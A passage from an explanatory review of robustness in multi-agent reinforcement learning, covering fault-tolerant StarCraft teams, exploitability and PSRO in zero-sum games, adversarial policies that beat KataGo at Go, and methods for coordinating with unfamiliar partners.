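| QMIX, no attack | 97.2% | 40.3% | 5.9% | 25.1% |
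| ERNIE | 97.1% | 54.7% | 7.1% | 29.2% |
| ROMANCE | 97.6% | 63.8% | 13.5% | 40.2% |
| WALL | 97.7% | **92.0%** | 14.3% | 37.9% |
| IBAL | **99.3%** | 85.8% | **86.2%** | **79.8%** |

The last column matters most, because none of the methods trained with a unit missing from the start. IBAL's units also learned to work around disruptions. When the attack drove the team's medic away, wounded units walked to it, were healed and returned to the fight. IBAL also works with algorithms other than QMIX. On three maps, MAPPO won between 5% and 11% of battles under the interaction-breaking attack, while MAPPO trained with IBAL won at least 95%.

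Two details weaken the result for disabled units. Lee, Kang and colleagues used tests with one disabled unit to help choose the maximum size of the smaller group, so those tests were not entirely new to the method. The average also obscures a poor score with three marines per side, where IBAL won only 25% of battles after losing one marine, probably because two marines can seldom beat three.

### What the protection costs

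Training a team to handle faults might make it perform worse when nothing is wrong. In Lee, Hwang and colleagues' experiments, plain QMIX won 98.7% of battles without an attack, while two older methods won fewer. RARL, which trains against a single adversary that adapts to the team, won 92.5%, and RAP, which draws from several adversaries, won 94.7%. On one map both fell to about 84%, though the results varied widely between training runs.

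WALL and IBAL show no such loss, but QMIX already wins nearly every battle on these maps, so a small loss of skill could go unnoticed. SMACv2, which randomises the units and their starting positions, leaves more room for differences. Without any attack, IBAL won 78%, 52% and 77% of battles on three SMACv2 maps, compared with 61%, 45% and 55% for QMIX. Some of this gain may come simply from more varied practice, since training with occasional random actions also raised the win rate on two of the three maps, in one case from 61% to 72%.

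Robust training is more likely to reduce performance in tasks where agents must infer meaning from each other's actions. In Hanabi, a hint is useful only if the other player trusts it. A player trained with unreliable partners has good reason to trust hints less, and MIR3's penalty discourages any strong reaction to them. Battles in which each unit can see the enemy directly don't test for this problem.

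The large number of fault patterns remains a problem for methods that train with an adversary. IBAL draws a new group in each episode rather than covering every possible group. With ten units and at most four in the smaller group, there are 386 possible groups, which is manageable. With 27 units and up to 13 in the smaller group, there are about 67 million, and the team would have to generalise from a tiny fraction of them. A stronger adversary can also stop the team from learning at all. On the map with eight marines per side, WALL was most robust when the attack went on to target three helpers, and less robust when it targeted four.

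The most serious drawback is overfitting to the training adversary. A team can adapt to one attacker, just as self-play agents adapt to their training partners. WALL's fall from 92% to 14% shows how poorly that adaptation may transfer to another attacker. Varying the attacks seems to help. WALL's teams were more robust when the attack picked its initial target at random than when it picked the most damaging one. Even training against random actions works reasonably well. Against Wolfpack, teams trained this way won 64% of battles in one study and 60% in the other, while teams trained against ROMANCE's evolved attackers won 59% and 64%.

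IBAL may have the same weakness as WALL. Both studies tested finished teams against attackers from other training runs rather than an adversary trained specifically to beat each team, the harder test used by Li, Guo and colleagues and by Li, Xu and colleagues. IBAL's 86% win rate therefore applies to a known kind of attack, and its worst-case win rate could be much lower. Neither study compared its method with the belief-based method or MIR3.

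## Training against opponents that search for weaknesses

Cooperating agents can fail with an unfamiliar teammate, but an agent in a two-player zero-sum game can protect itself against every opponent by playing its part of a Nash equilibrium. It then earns, on average, at least a fixed amount, called the value of the game, because the opponent cannot gain by deviating and the agent loses only what the opponent gains.

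In theory, a change of opponent should do no harm in a two-player zero-sum game. If two training runs reach different exact equilibria, the first player from one run can meet the second player from the other, and both will earn exactly what they earned in training. This is because each player guarantees itself at least the game's value for its side, and the two values sum to zero, so neither can earn more. The problem in the lever game, where optimal policies from separate runs usually fail together, therefore cannot arise.

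### Exploitability

Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of this guarantee. It is the return of an opponent that plays its best response, minus what the opponent would get at equilibrium:

$$\text{Exploitability}(\pi_1) = \max_{\pi_2} J_2(\pi_1, \pi_2) - v_2$$

Here $v_2$ is the value of the game to the opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, that value is 0.

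| Probability of rock, paper, scissors | Best response | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | Paper | 1 |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | Paper | 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | Paper | 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | Any | 0 |

The last row is the equilibrium. No opponent can beat it on average, but it does not win as much as possible against weak opponents. For example, it only breaks even against an opponent that always plays rock, while playing paper would win every round.

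Self-play scores do not measure exploitability. Two agents that always play rock in rock-paper-scissors draw every round, so they have the same average score as two equilibrium players.

### Where the guarantee stops

With three players, one player's loss need not be any particular opponent's gain, so the argument fails. Suppose three players each choose heads or tails, and a player who differs from the other two pays 1 to each of them. All three choosing heads is an equilibrium, because anyone who switches alone loses 2. But if the other two players come from a training run that settled on tails, an agent that still chooses heads loses 2 every time. Randomising does not restore the guarantee, because if the other two secretly agree to follow the same coin toss, the agent loses 1 on average whatever it does. Lanctot and colleagues warn that a best response to an equilibrium among several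 players can overfit to that equilibrium.

A different difficulty for two-player agents is that their strategies are only approximate. A strategy with a known exploitability of 0.01 would be nearly as good as an exact one, but nobody can calculate exploitability in a large game, and a good average score is weak evidence that it is low. Suppose a program always misplays a certain kind of position, which comes up in one self-play game out of 100,000. The flaw barely affects its results in training, yet an opponent that can steer every game into such a position wins every game.

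Go has about 10¹⁷² possible states, too many to compute an exact best response, so researchers can only train an opponent to look for weaknesses. The opponent's gain is a lower bound on exploitability, since a better opponent might gain more.

### Policy-space response oracles

One way to use such opponents in training is to keep every policy found so far and prepare for a mixture of them. Lanctot and colleagues, who introduced joint-policy correlation, the measure of what agents lose when they swap partners, proposed an algorithm of this kind called policy-space response oracles (PSRO):

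1. Give each player a population containing one policy, such as random play.
2. Simulate every combination of policies and record the average returns in a payoff table.
3. Compute a mixture over each player's population from the table.
4. For each player, train a new policy by reinforcement learning against fixed opponents drawn from the other players' mixtures.
5. Add the new policies to the populations and return to step 2.

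The choice of mixture in step 3 turns PSRO into several older methods.

| Method | What the new policy trains against |
|---|---|
| Independent learning | The opponent's current policy, which is still learning |
| Iterated best response | The opponent's latest finished policy |
| Fictitious play | All the opponent's finished policies, equally often |
| Double oracle | The opponent's part of a Nash equilibrium of the payoff table (two players) |

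In rock-paper-scissors, suppose both populations start with rock. The best response is paper. Iterated best response then moves to scissors, returns to rock, and repeats this cycle forever. Fictitious play trains against an equal mixture of rock and paper, to which the best response is paper again, so the round adds no new policy. Double oracle trains against the equilibrium of the payoff table for rock and paper, which is paper, so it adds scissors. With all three policies in the population, the equilibrium is the uniform mixture and the search ends.

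Double oracle always reaches an equilibrium of a finite two-player game if its best responses are exact, but it may have to list every strategy first. Lanctot and colleagues cite evidence that many games need only a small share of their strategies, though this isn't guaranteed for a game like Go. They also worry that policies trained only against equilibrium play will play poorly in situations that equilibrium play never reaches. Their version of double oracle therefore gives each policy in a population of $K + 1$ a probability of at least $\gamma/(K+1)$. With $\gamma = 0.4$ and eleven policies, even the worst policy appears in at least 3.6% of games.

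Training the policies one after another is slow, and with ten players and ten policies each, the payoff table has 10 billion entries. Deep cognitive hierarchies is a parallel version that fixes the number of levels in advance and trains them all at once. Each level trains against a mixture of slightly outdated copies of the levels below it, and the mixture is estimated from play, so the table doesn't have to be stored. In laser tag, this method with ten levels greatly reduced the losses from swapping partners.

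| Map | Loss, independent learning | Trained together | Trained separately | Loss, parallel PSRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| small2 | 34.2% | 28.20 | 26.63 | 5.5% |
| small3 | 62.5% | 27.00 | 23.45 | 8.2% |
| small4 | 71.7% | 18.72 | 15.90 | 15.0% |

(The two means for small3 actually give a loss of 13.1%, so the improvement on that map may be a little smaller than reported.)

The first few levels gave most of the benefit. On small4, three levels reduced the loss to 24.6% and five levels reduced it to 15.6%. The method also lowered scores in games where swapping partners had never been a problem. In pathfind, the score of agents trained together fell from 108.73 to 90.15.

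The zero-sum guarantee cannot explain these results, because laser tag is not a zero-sum game, as a player who is hit loses no points. A simpler explanation is that the agents had practised with many partners. The new partners came from the same algorithm, so the test did not include an opponent that searched for weaknesses.

Lanctot and colleagues got a better idea of exploitability from Leduc poker, a six-card game, in which they compared PSRO and its parallel version with a neural form of fictitious play. Both versions of PSRO improved faster at first and won more against fixed opponents, but fictitious play ended up less exploitable. Lanctot and colleagues suspect this is because PSRO picks one whole policy before the game starts, whereas fictitious play learns an average strategy for each decision, including those deep in the game.

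### Attacks by an ordinary player

An adversarial policy is an opponent trained to make one particular agent, the victim, perform badly. It can influence the victim only through its actions in the game, not by altering the victim's sensors or the rules. Gleave and colleagues attacked simulated humanoids this way in 2020. The humanoids had learned by self-play but performed below human level, as Tseng, McLean and colleagues point out in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), so they may have been vulnerable only because they weren't very good.

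In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) chose a much stronger victim, KataGo, which was the strongest open-source Go program at the time. In Go, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and a group of stones is captured when it has no empty points next to it. KataGo learned by self-play. Before each move, it searches possible continuations, and researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines. Tseng and colleagues put the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits for one later version of KataGo.

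The attack trains a new network by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo:

1. The adversary starts from random weights and faces an early, weak version of KataGo.
2. When it searches for a move, it uses KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. It can query this network but cannot see its weights.
3. It learns only from its own moves, so that it learns to beat KataGo and not to imitate it.
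4. Once it wins often enough, it moves on to a later version of KataGo, and then to one with more search.

The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. A hand-written rule against early passing stopped this attack completely.

### How a weak strategy beat KataGo

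Wang and colleagues then repeated the attack against the patched program. The new adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo plays far above human strength. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits, which takes over an hour per move even on expensive home computers. The value of the game is a 50% win rate if each player takes each colour equally often, so the first result means that KataGo's exploitability is at least 47 percentage points out of a possible 50.

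The adversary gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. A human would notice the threat and could prevent it by capturing the small group inside the ring first.

Amateurs can beat the adversary, even though it beats KataGo, a program that beats professionals. Since KataGo also beats amateurs, the results form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. The amateurs' wins also show that the adversary beats KataGo by exploiting a specific flaw, not by being the better player.

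A Go expert on the team learned the trick from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top KataGo bot on a public server. The expert even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional virtually unbeatable. By contrast, the professional Shin Jin-seo had a two-stone head start when he beat KataGo in July 2026, according to 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*.

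The same weakness exists in other programs. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both superhuman. These rates are low, but people have used the ring attack successfully against both. In the discussion of *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, an experienced Go player suggests that the adversary is overfitted to KataGo's habits, so it leaves openings that KataGo happens not to take. Another program may take them by chance, without detecting the attack.

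### Three defences

Tseng and colleagues tested three defences, each time training new adversaries against the defended program.

KataGo's developers had already tried the first defence. From December 2022, they started 0.08% of self-play games from hand-made positions containing rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternately trained the victim and the adversary for nine rounds. The victim played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which gradually combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

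| Defence | Adversary | Adversary's win rate | Share of defender's compute | Defender's visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original ring attack | 97% | 10% | 4,096 |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 91% | 6% | 512 |
| | New ring attack | 65% | 13% | 4,096 |
| | Same | 27% | 13% | 65,536 |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | New ring attack | 75% | 9% | 4,096 |
| | Same | 56% | 9% | 65,536 |
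| Nine rounds | Ninth-round adversary | 59% | 26% | 4,096 |
| | Same | 42% | 26% | 65,536 |
| | Fresh adversary | 81% | 5% | 512 |
| Vision transformer | Adapted ring attack | 78% | 467% | 65,536 |

(Wang and colleagues had put the original attack's share at 14%, using a lower estimate of KataGo's training compute.)

The compute shares include the training of whatever network the adversary started from. The adversary that beat the May 2024 version took 3,671 GPU-days in all, but 3,378 of those had gone into an earlier adversary. The additional training used only 0.7% as much compute as KataGo's training. The 467% for the transformer is also misleading, because most of that compute went into the original attack on KataGo. Adapting the attack took about 409 more GPU-days, or 73% of the 563 that Tseng and colleagues had used to train the transformer.

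Training on hand-made positions stopped the original adversary, but one of the new adversaries found a weakness unrelated to rings. In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then cannot recapture, because the move would illegally repeat an earlier board position.

Nine rounds of training had a similar result. The final victim beat all the earlier adversaries but not the ninth or the fresh one. The fresh adversary is the better test because it started from a network that had not yet discovered rings and still learned a ring attack. The training also made the program worse at ordinary Go. With equal search, the original KataGo beat the hardened version in 66% of games.

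### What the defences gained

The defended programs were harder to beat, especially with more search. At 4,096 visits, the strongest adversary's win rate fell from 97% against the undefended program to 75% against the May 2024 version and 59% against the version after nine rounds. The fresh adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. These win rates are lower bounds, since more training or a better method might raise them.

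Search helps because it lets a program look ahead to a capture that its network missed. But it can also waste effort on other moves, because the network keeps rating the dangerous ones as safe. That would explain why the gift attack, which depends on only a few moves, weakens faster than the ring attacks as search increases.

Tseng and colleagues call a program human-robust if a person of ordinary skill could not take over at any point and consistently get a much better result. None of the defended programs meets this standard, because an amateur can easily avoid the blunders that lose these games.

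### Why rings fool the programs

An early explanation for KataGo's weakness was its convolutional network. Such a network might learn to judge whether a group is safe by passing information from stone to neighbouring stone, which could go wrong when the stones form a loop. The transformer result suggests that this is not the whole explanation. The transformer program learned only from its own games, yet even the original adversary, trained against KataGo, beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. But the transformer was much weaker than KataGo, at about top human level with 32,768 visits, so a larger one might do better.

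Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, found that architecture matters to some extent. They mixed convolutional and transformer layers and trained the network on human games. In 24 games from the original attack, this reduced what they call the attack probability from 70.44% to 23.91%. However, the test used recorded games, and KataGo's hand-made positions also worked well until someone trained a new adversary.

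The lack of variety in self-play is a more convincing explanation. Large rings rarely form when two copies of the same program play each other, so the network gets little training on them. This explanation fits the finding that including rings in a tiny share of training games was enough to defeat the original adversary. Wang and colleagues also found that the network's internal activity on ring positions differed mainly in a few channels of one layer, and that training on the hand-made positions changed the same channels.

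The programs also generalise poorly from the rings they have seen, which lack of experience does not explain. Rings vary in size, in the shape of the group inside and in how many empty points surround each group. A person would see these as variations on one idea, but the hardened programs seem to learn them almost separately. If rings differed in just ten independent yes-or-no features, there would be 1,024 kinds to learn. Finding each new attack also takes a lot of compute. In the nine-round experiment, the adversaries used 18 times as much as the victims.

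Tseng and colleagues suggest more efficient ways to find attacks, or training methods such as PSRO that maintain a population of strategies. Their nine-round procedure partly resembles PSRO, but nearly all its adversaries were derived from earlier ones and used the same basic trick. A population would help only if its members found different weaknesses, and nobody has yet shown that PSRO can produce such a population at the scale of Go.

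### Newer Go programs

KataGo has since adopted its own transformer design. According to *Transformers are here*, by the Go analysis service AI Sensei, the new networks misread complicated fights less often. Better play is weak evidence of robustness, because KataGo was already superhuman when the ring attack beat it. No one appears to have published results for a new adversary trained against the transformer networks.

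Testing agents against old adversaries is not enough to show that they are robust, because an evaluator has to tune the attack to each defence. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) illustrates this with a different kind of attack, one that corrupts an agent's observations. It tested six defences against 432 attackers that differed only in their training settings. The strongest 5% of attackers against one defence had little overlap with the strongest 5% against another.

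A newly trained adversary can appear to be failing for a long time before it succeeds. In the discussion of *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, one of the researchers behind the KataGo attack recalls that the team considered cancelling the training run after the early-passing patch. They continued it because they had idle processors, and the adversary began to win a few days later.

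## Training to cooperate with unfamiliar partners

No equilibrium strategy protects a cooperating agent against every partner, because the agent's score depends on whether its habits fit its partner's. Researchers define the problem of working with an unfamiliar partner in two ways that differ in their assumptions about that partner.

### Ad hoc teamwork and zero-shot coordination

In 2010, Stone and colleagues posed the problem of ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent joins teammates it has never met and has no chance to agree on anything with them beforehand, as when a robot joins another group's football team. Wang, Nativi and colleagues, who developed ROTATE, assume only that the teammates are competent, meaning that each would earn an average return of at least $K$ when paired with its best response. The agent has to tell the teammates apart from the history of play.

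Hu and colleagues make a stronger assumption in their version, zero-shot coordination. Several designers who know the game train their agents separately, and the agents then meet once with fixed policies. Each designer can assume that the others also prepared their agents for unfamiliar partners.

This assumption changes the best strategy in the lever game, where matching on the odd lever gives a reward of 0.9 and matching on any of the other nine gives 1. An ad hoc agent with several rounds to play should learn which lever its partner prefers and pull the same one, while an agent built for zero-shot coordination should pull the odd lever from the start. In practice, researchers don't always keep the two terms distinct. Many papers on zero-shot coordination now test their agents with people, who have made no such preparations.

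### Removing arbitrary conventions

Hu and colleagues' method, Other-Play, needs a list of the game's symmetries. A symmetry φ is a relabelling of states, actions and observations that leaves the transitions and rewards unchanged. Swapping two levers that pay 1 is a symmetry, but swapping one of them with the odd lever is not. Self-play maximises $J(\pi_1,\pi_2)$, whereas Other-Play maximises the average return with a randomly relabelled partner:

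$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\phi} \big[ J(\pi_1, \phi(\pi_2)) \big]$$

In each training episode, every agent sees the game through its own random relabelling. Suppose the policy pulls the odd lever with probability $p$. Relabelling spreads the partner's other choices evenly over the remaining nine levers, so the Other-Play return is

$$0.9\,p^2 + \frac{(1-p)^2}{9}$$

The expected reward is 0.11 if the agents never pull the odd lever and 0.9 if they always do. A learning algorithm could still get stuck at the worse solution, since pulling the odd lever is the better choice only if the partner pulls it more than about 11% of the time. Hu and colleagues' agents learned to pull the odd lever and scored 0.9 both in training and with agents from other training runs. In Hanabi, Other-Play agents scored higher than self-play agents when paired with agents from other training runs and, in preliminary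 tests, with people.

Other-Play requires the designer to know the game's symmetries beforehand. Gessler and colleagues point out that no single set of symmetries works for all of Overcooked, because they depend on the kitchen. Other-Play can also leave ties between equally good strategies. Suppose two players try to choose the same lever from two identical ones, twice, and see each other's first choice. If their first choices happen to match, they can both repeat that lever or both switch to the other. Relabelling the levers does not favour either rule, so separate training runs may learn different ones. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) proves that Other-Play can be suboptimal in a two-stage lever game and adds a rule for breaking ties.

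Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) object in *ConventionPlay* that people don't always settle on the neutral choice, even when one exists, because their conventions come from personal experience.

### Training with many partners

Population methods keep the conventions and try to prepare the agent for all of them. Given a set of partners $\mathcal{P}$, they train one policy for the best average return:

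$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi' \sim \mathcal{P}} \big[ J(\pi, \pi') \big]$$

In fictitious co-play (FCP), the set of training partners contains self-play agents from several runs and copies saved earlier in their training, which represent less skilled partners. Strouse (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, reports that FCP agents scored significantly higher than self-play agents when paired with unfamiliar agents and people. They also did better than agents trained with a model of human play. Maximum-entropy populations (MEP) add a reward for varied behaviour while the partners are learning.

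A finite set of training partners can miss some conventions. If four agents must each go to a different one of four destinations, there are 24 ways to assign them, and eight self-play teams cover at most a third of these assignments.

Generative models are used to create partners missing from the training population. One method, GAMMA, trains a variational autoencoder on recordings of a partner population. An encoder compresses a partner's recorded play into a short list of numbers, $z$, and a decoder predicts the partner's next action from $z$ and the history of play. Training rewards accurate predictions and penalises values of $z$ that stray from a standard normal distribution. Each new $z$ sampled from that distribution then produces a new partner, and the agent trains with many of these. The new partners are blends of recorded ones, so they probably won't use conventions unlike any in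 the recordings.

The recordings are less informative when agents see only their surroundings, because quite different partners can look alike when they are out of view. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) trains one encoder on both agents' combined views, then a second to match it from a single view. The agent also learns to predict where a hidden partner is and what it will do next. In an open kitchen with 12 unfamiliar partners, it scored 249 and GAMMA scored 163. The better encoder alone accounted for about 18 points of that 86-point difference. In a kitchen that forces a strict division of labour, the method scored 25.4 and the best alternative 24.0, a difference well within the margin of error.

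Another way to get variety is to change the environment. Cross-environment cooperation (CEC), the method described earlier that uses randomly rearranged kitchens, is meant to teach general habits such as keeping out of a partner's way. It requires a kitchen generator and a lot of training.

### State blocking

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, get some of the same variety from a single environment. They pick a state $\tilde{s}$ that the agents have visited and train partners to stay away from it, using the reward

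$$\tilde{r} = r - \frac{\alpha}{\|s' - \tilde{s}\| + \epsilon}$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, α sets the penalty's strength, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A partner that must avoid one corridor finds another route, so blocking different states produces partners that do the same job in different ways. The main agent trains half the time with copies of itself and half with these partners, without being told which state is blocked. Blocking the only plate dispenser would produce a useless partner, so the algorithm gradually stops choosing states if blocking them makes the team perform much worse.

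Kang and colleagues compared the methods in the four-destination task and in Overcooked. The table gives average scores with partners from other runs of the same method.

| Training | Four destinations | Counter Circuit | Coordination Ring | Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 77 | 32 | 41 | 10 |
| FCP | 236 | 107 | 166 | 140 |
| MEP | 128 | 83 | 143 | 43 |
| GAMMA | 146 | 74 | 142 | 129 |
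| CEC | – | 52 | 175 | 81 |
| State blocking | **957** | **168** | **316** | **160** |

In the four-destination task, every method scored above 940 with its own partners, so the methods differed almost entirely in how well they coordinated with new ones. In Counter Circuit, FCP scored about the same with its own partners (103) as with new ones (107), but self-play agents scored 158 with their own. FCP's gap is therefore small partly because it scored lower with its own partners, though it scored far higher than self-play with new ones. State blocking had a larger gap than FCP but scored higher with both its own partners (246) and new ones (168).

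In Counter Circuit, removing either kind of partner lowered the score with strangers, from 168 to 38 without the blocked partners and to 69 without the copies. The comparison with CEC favours state blocking somewhat, because Kang and colleagues tuned state blocking's settings for each environment. It also does not test CEC's main advantage, the ability to work in new kitchens. However, CEC used 3 billion training steps and state blocking only 30 million.

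### Why an adversary refuses to cooperate

All these methods rely on training partners that happen to expose the agent's weaknesses. Adversarial training searches for weaknesses directly, which worked against Go programs. When the reward is shared, however, an adversary can lower the agent's score most easily by refusing to cooperate.

Lauffer and colleagues call this self-sabotage. Their remedy is the rationality requirement described earlier, which makes the adversary play a best response to some policy the agent could have:

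$$\min_{\pi_{adv}} U(\pi, \pi_{adv}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi_{adv} \in BR(\pi') \text{ for some } \pi'$$

In their small cooperative game, this rules out E, the action that always earns −1. If the agent plays A, the adversary's most harmful remaining choice is D, which is the best response to B. The agent can learn from this, because playing B more often raises its score. In the only equilibrium, the agent plays A and B equally often, which guarantees a score of 0.5.

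Sabotage also spoils the search for varied partners. An approach called adversarial diversity trains several pairs to score well within each pair and badly across pairs. Lauffer and colleagues give this example, in which one player picks a row and the other a column:

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The natural solution is for one pair to play (A, C) and the other (B, E). Each pair scores 1, and mixed pairs score 0. If the first pair switches from C to D, its score falls by 0.1, but the mixed pair (B, D) now scores −1. If the objective rewards low scores in mixed pairs with weight λ, the switch changes it by λ − 0.1, which is a gain at the weight of 0.25 that Lauffer and colleagues use in their experiments. D scores lower than C whichever row the other player picks, so it is never a best response and the rationality requirement excludes it.

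### Enforcing rationality with manipulators

Checking whether a neural network's policy is a best response to some other policy would be very hard. Rational policy gradient, Lauffer and colleagues' algorithm, enforces this indirectly. It gives each adversary a training partner called a manipulator. The adversary only ever tries to earn reward, mostly with its manipulator in a separate copy of the game. The manipulator chooses its own behaviour so that the habits the adversary learns turn out badly with the agent under test. Each update has four steps:

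1. Copy the adversary and let the copy take a few learning steps with the manipulator.
2. Let the updated copy play with the agent under test, and record the score.
3. Adjust the manipulator in the direction that would have lowered this score, by following the effect of its behaviour through the copy's learning steps.
4. Let the real adversary take one learning step with the adjusted manipulator.

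In the first example, the manipulator would play B until the adversary had learned D. The adversary also spends part of its training, usually 5–20%, with the agent itself. Otherwise, the manipulator could lower the score just by keeping the adversary away from the situations it will face.

In the Cramped Room kitchen, two earlier diversity methods produced agents that scored 240 and 220 with their own partners but only 1.25 and 2 with each other's. The agents stood in front of the plate dispenser to block their partner. Agents trained with manipulators scored 240 in both cases. Lauffer and colleagues conclude that this kitchen has very little genuine diversity. That is hard to reconcile with their own finding that a rational counterclockwise partner cut a self-play agent's score there to 4.6. The kitchen seems to allow conflicting habits, but agents trained with manipulators learn to accommodate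 them.

The same agents did well with partners from other algorithms. In Forced Coordination, they worked almost perfectly with any partner when their role was to receive ingredients, while two groups of self-play agents could not work with each other at all. In Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, they scored much higher with agents from other runs than self-play agents did.

No version of adversarial diversity was robust to everything. In a coin-collecting game, players earn up to 1 for matching colours and cannot see each other's position. Agents from the manipulator version averaged 0.98 in training, but only 0.25 against a rational adversary that maximised their regret. A self-play agent fell to 0.16, while agents that had trained against a regret-maximising adversary scored 0.84.

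The method is also slow to train. Adversarial diversity takes about twice as long as training without it, and adding manipulators makes it about three times slower again. There is also no proof that the adversaries end up rational.

### Generating partners by regret

ROTATE alternates between training a new teammate that the agent cooperates with poorly and training the agent with the teammates generated so far. The generator seeks teammates with high regret, defined as $V - W$, where $V$ is the teammate's return with its best response and $W$ is its return with the agent. Regret is close to zero for a teammate that no partner can work with, so this objective does not favor such teammates.

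Regret alone still allows some sabotage. In the second game, suppose the agent plays B. Its regret is 1 − 0 = 1 against C and 0.9 − (−1) = 1.9 against D, so a generator that maximises regret chooses D. Wang, Nativi and colleagues therefore add a reward for competence and maximise $V - W + \lambda V$. If $R_{max}$ is the highest return that any teammate can earn with its best response, and $R_{min}$ the lowest that any can earn with the agent, the chosen teammate satisfies

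$$V \ge \frac{\lambda R_{max} + R_{min}}{\lambda + 1}$$

The most competent teammate scores at least $\lambda R_{max}$ on this objective, because its $W$ is at most $R_{max}$. The chosen teammate must score at least as much, and its $W$ is at least $R_{min}$, which gives the bound. With returns between 0 and 10, λ = 1 guarantees a competence of at least 5, and λ = 4 guarantees at least 8.

A larger λ makes the partners more cooperative but less revealing. In the second game, the generator selects C over D only when λ is above 9, whereas the rationality requirement excludes D outright. D still has some use as a training partner, because an agent that switches to A earns 0.9 with it.

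This bound covers only play from the start of an episode, so ROTATE applies the same objective from every state visited during training. It significantly outperformed earlier methods when paired with unseen teammates in Overcooked and a foraging game.

### Working out the partner's strategy during play

If partners have conflicting conventions, no training set can produce one fixed behaviour that suits them all, so the agent has to adapt while it plays.

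TALENTS, from *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), starts with the same kind of generative model as GAMMA but groups the partners it produces into a small number of strategy types. The agent learns a response to each type. During play, every type predicts the partner's next action, and types that predict well gain weight. If type $c$ gave probability $p_c$ to the action the partner actually took, its weight changes in two steps:

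$$\tilde{w}_c \propto w_c \, p_c^{\,\eta}, \qquad w_c \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\tilde{w}_c + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

Here η sets the speed of learning, and $K$ is the number of types. The second step returns a little weight to every type, so the agent can adapt faster when a partner changes strategy. Suppose there are two types, the correct type gives each observed action a probability of 0.8 and the other gives it 0.2, and η is 1. If the partner switches after 50 actions, an agent without the second step needs more than 50 further actions to notice. An agent that uses the second step with α = 0.1 needs two.

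The researchers tested TALENTS with 12 unfamiliar partners in four kitchens of a cooking game with order deadlines, using three training populations. It had the highest average in every kitchen except Forced Coordination, where a plain best response to the population did better with all three populations (79 against 57 in one case). The researchers suggest that practice with many unskilled partners gave TALENTS too little reward to learn from in that kitchen. When a partner is unlike any known type, the agent can only do about as well as its response to the nearest one.

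### Learning in context

A transformer can in principle learn directly from the record of past episodes, without using partner types. *CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) trained one to predict the next action of the best response to a given partner. The training data came from 36 partners, each with a hidden preference, such as standing still or avoiding dishes. During play, the model's parameters stay fixed, and it takes the five most recent episodes as input.

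Across five kitchens, CooT earned on average 57% of what a best response would have earned, compared with 44% for the strongest population method, hidden-utility self-play (HSP). Much of that lead comes from one kitchen, where CooT reached 96% and HSP 53%. Plain imitation of the same data reached 94% there, so adaptation explains little of the difference. In the other four kitchens, CooT averaged 47% and HSP 42%. CooT still adapted to sudden changes of partner, recovering within six episodes and in under four on average.

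In their benchmark, Jing and colleagues trained similar transformers with 80 partners and tested them with hand-written ones, with much less encouraging results. In familiar kitchens, the two main methods averaged 8.1 and 7.4, and random play also averaged 7.4. In new kitchens, the methods averaged 2.6 and 6.9, compared with 8.0 for random play. Larger models helped only modestly. Longer histories and information about the partner's actions did not consistently improve results.

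Some of these kitchens are poor tests of adaptation. In four of the six familiar ones, neither the trained agents nor random play scored above 0 with the two least capable families of partner, and all scored between 35 and 40 with the most capable family, which can cook alone. The failure to adapt is clearer in a wide kitchen where random play scored 0 and the trained agents averaged −8 and −16, which means they delivered wrong orders.

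CooT and one of the failed methods share a basic design. CooT's test partners came from the same generator as its training partners, while Jing and colleagues deliberately tested with a different kind of partner. But the methods also failed with unfamiliar partners trained by reinforcement learning, so the change of partner type cannot fully explain the failures. The cooks in Jing and colleagues' tests also see only a 5 × 5 area, which makes a partner's habits harder to identify.

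### Partners that can adapt too

When an agent trained to follow its partner's convention is paired with another follower, each may wait for the other to commit, or they may settle on a poor convention although both have learned a better one.

ConventionPlay trains for this case in three stages. Sriraman and colleagues first train partners that each follow one convention, and group them by which ones work well together. They then train adaptive partners that each know several conventions but never all of them. Finally, the main agent trains with both kinds of partner. It learns to try to establish a better convention first, and to adapt to the partner if the partner doesn't follow.

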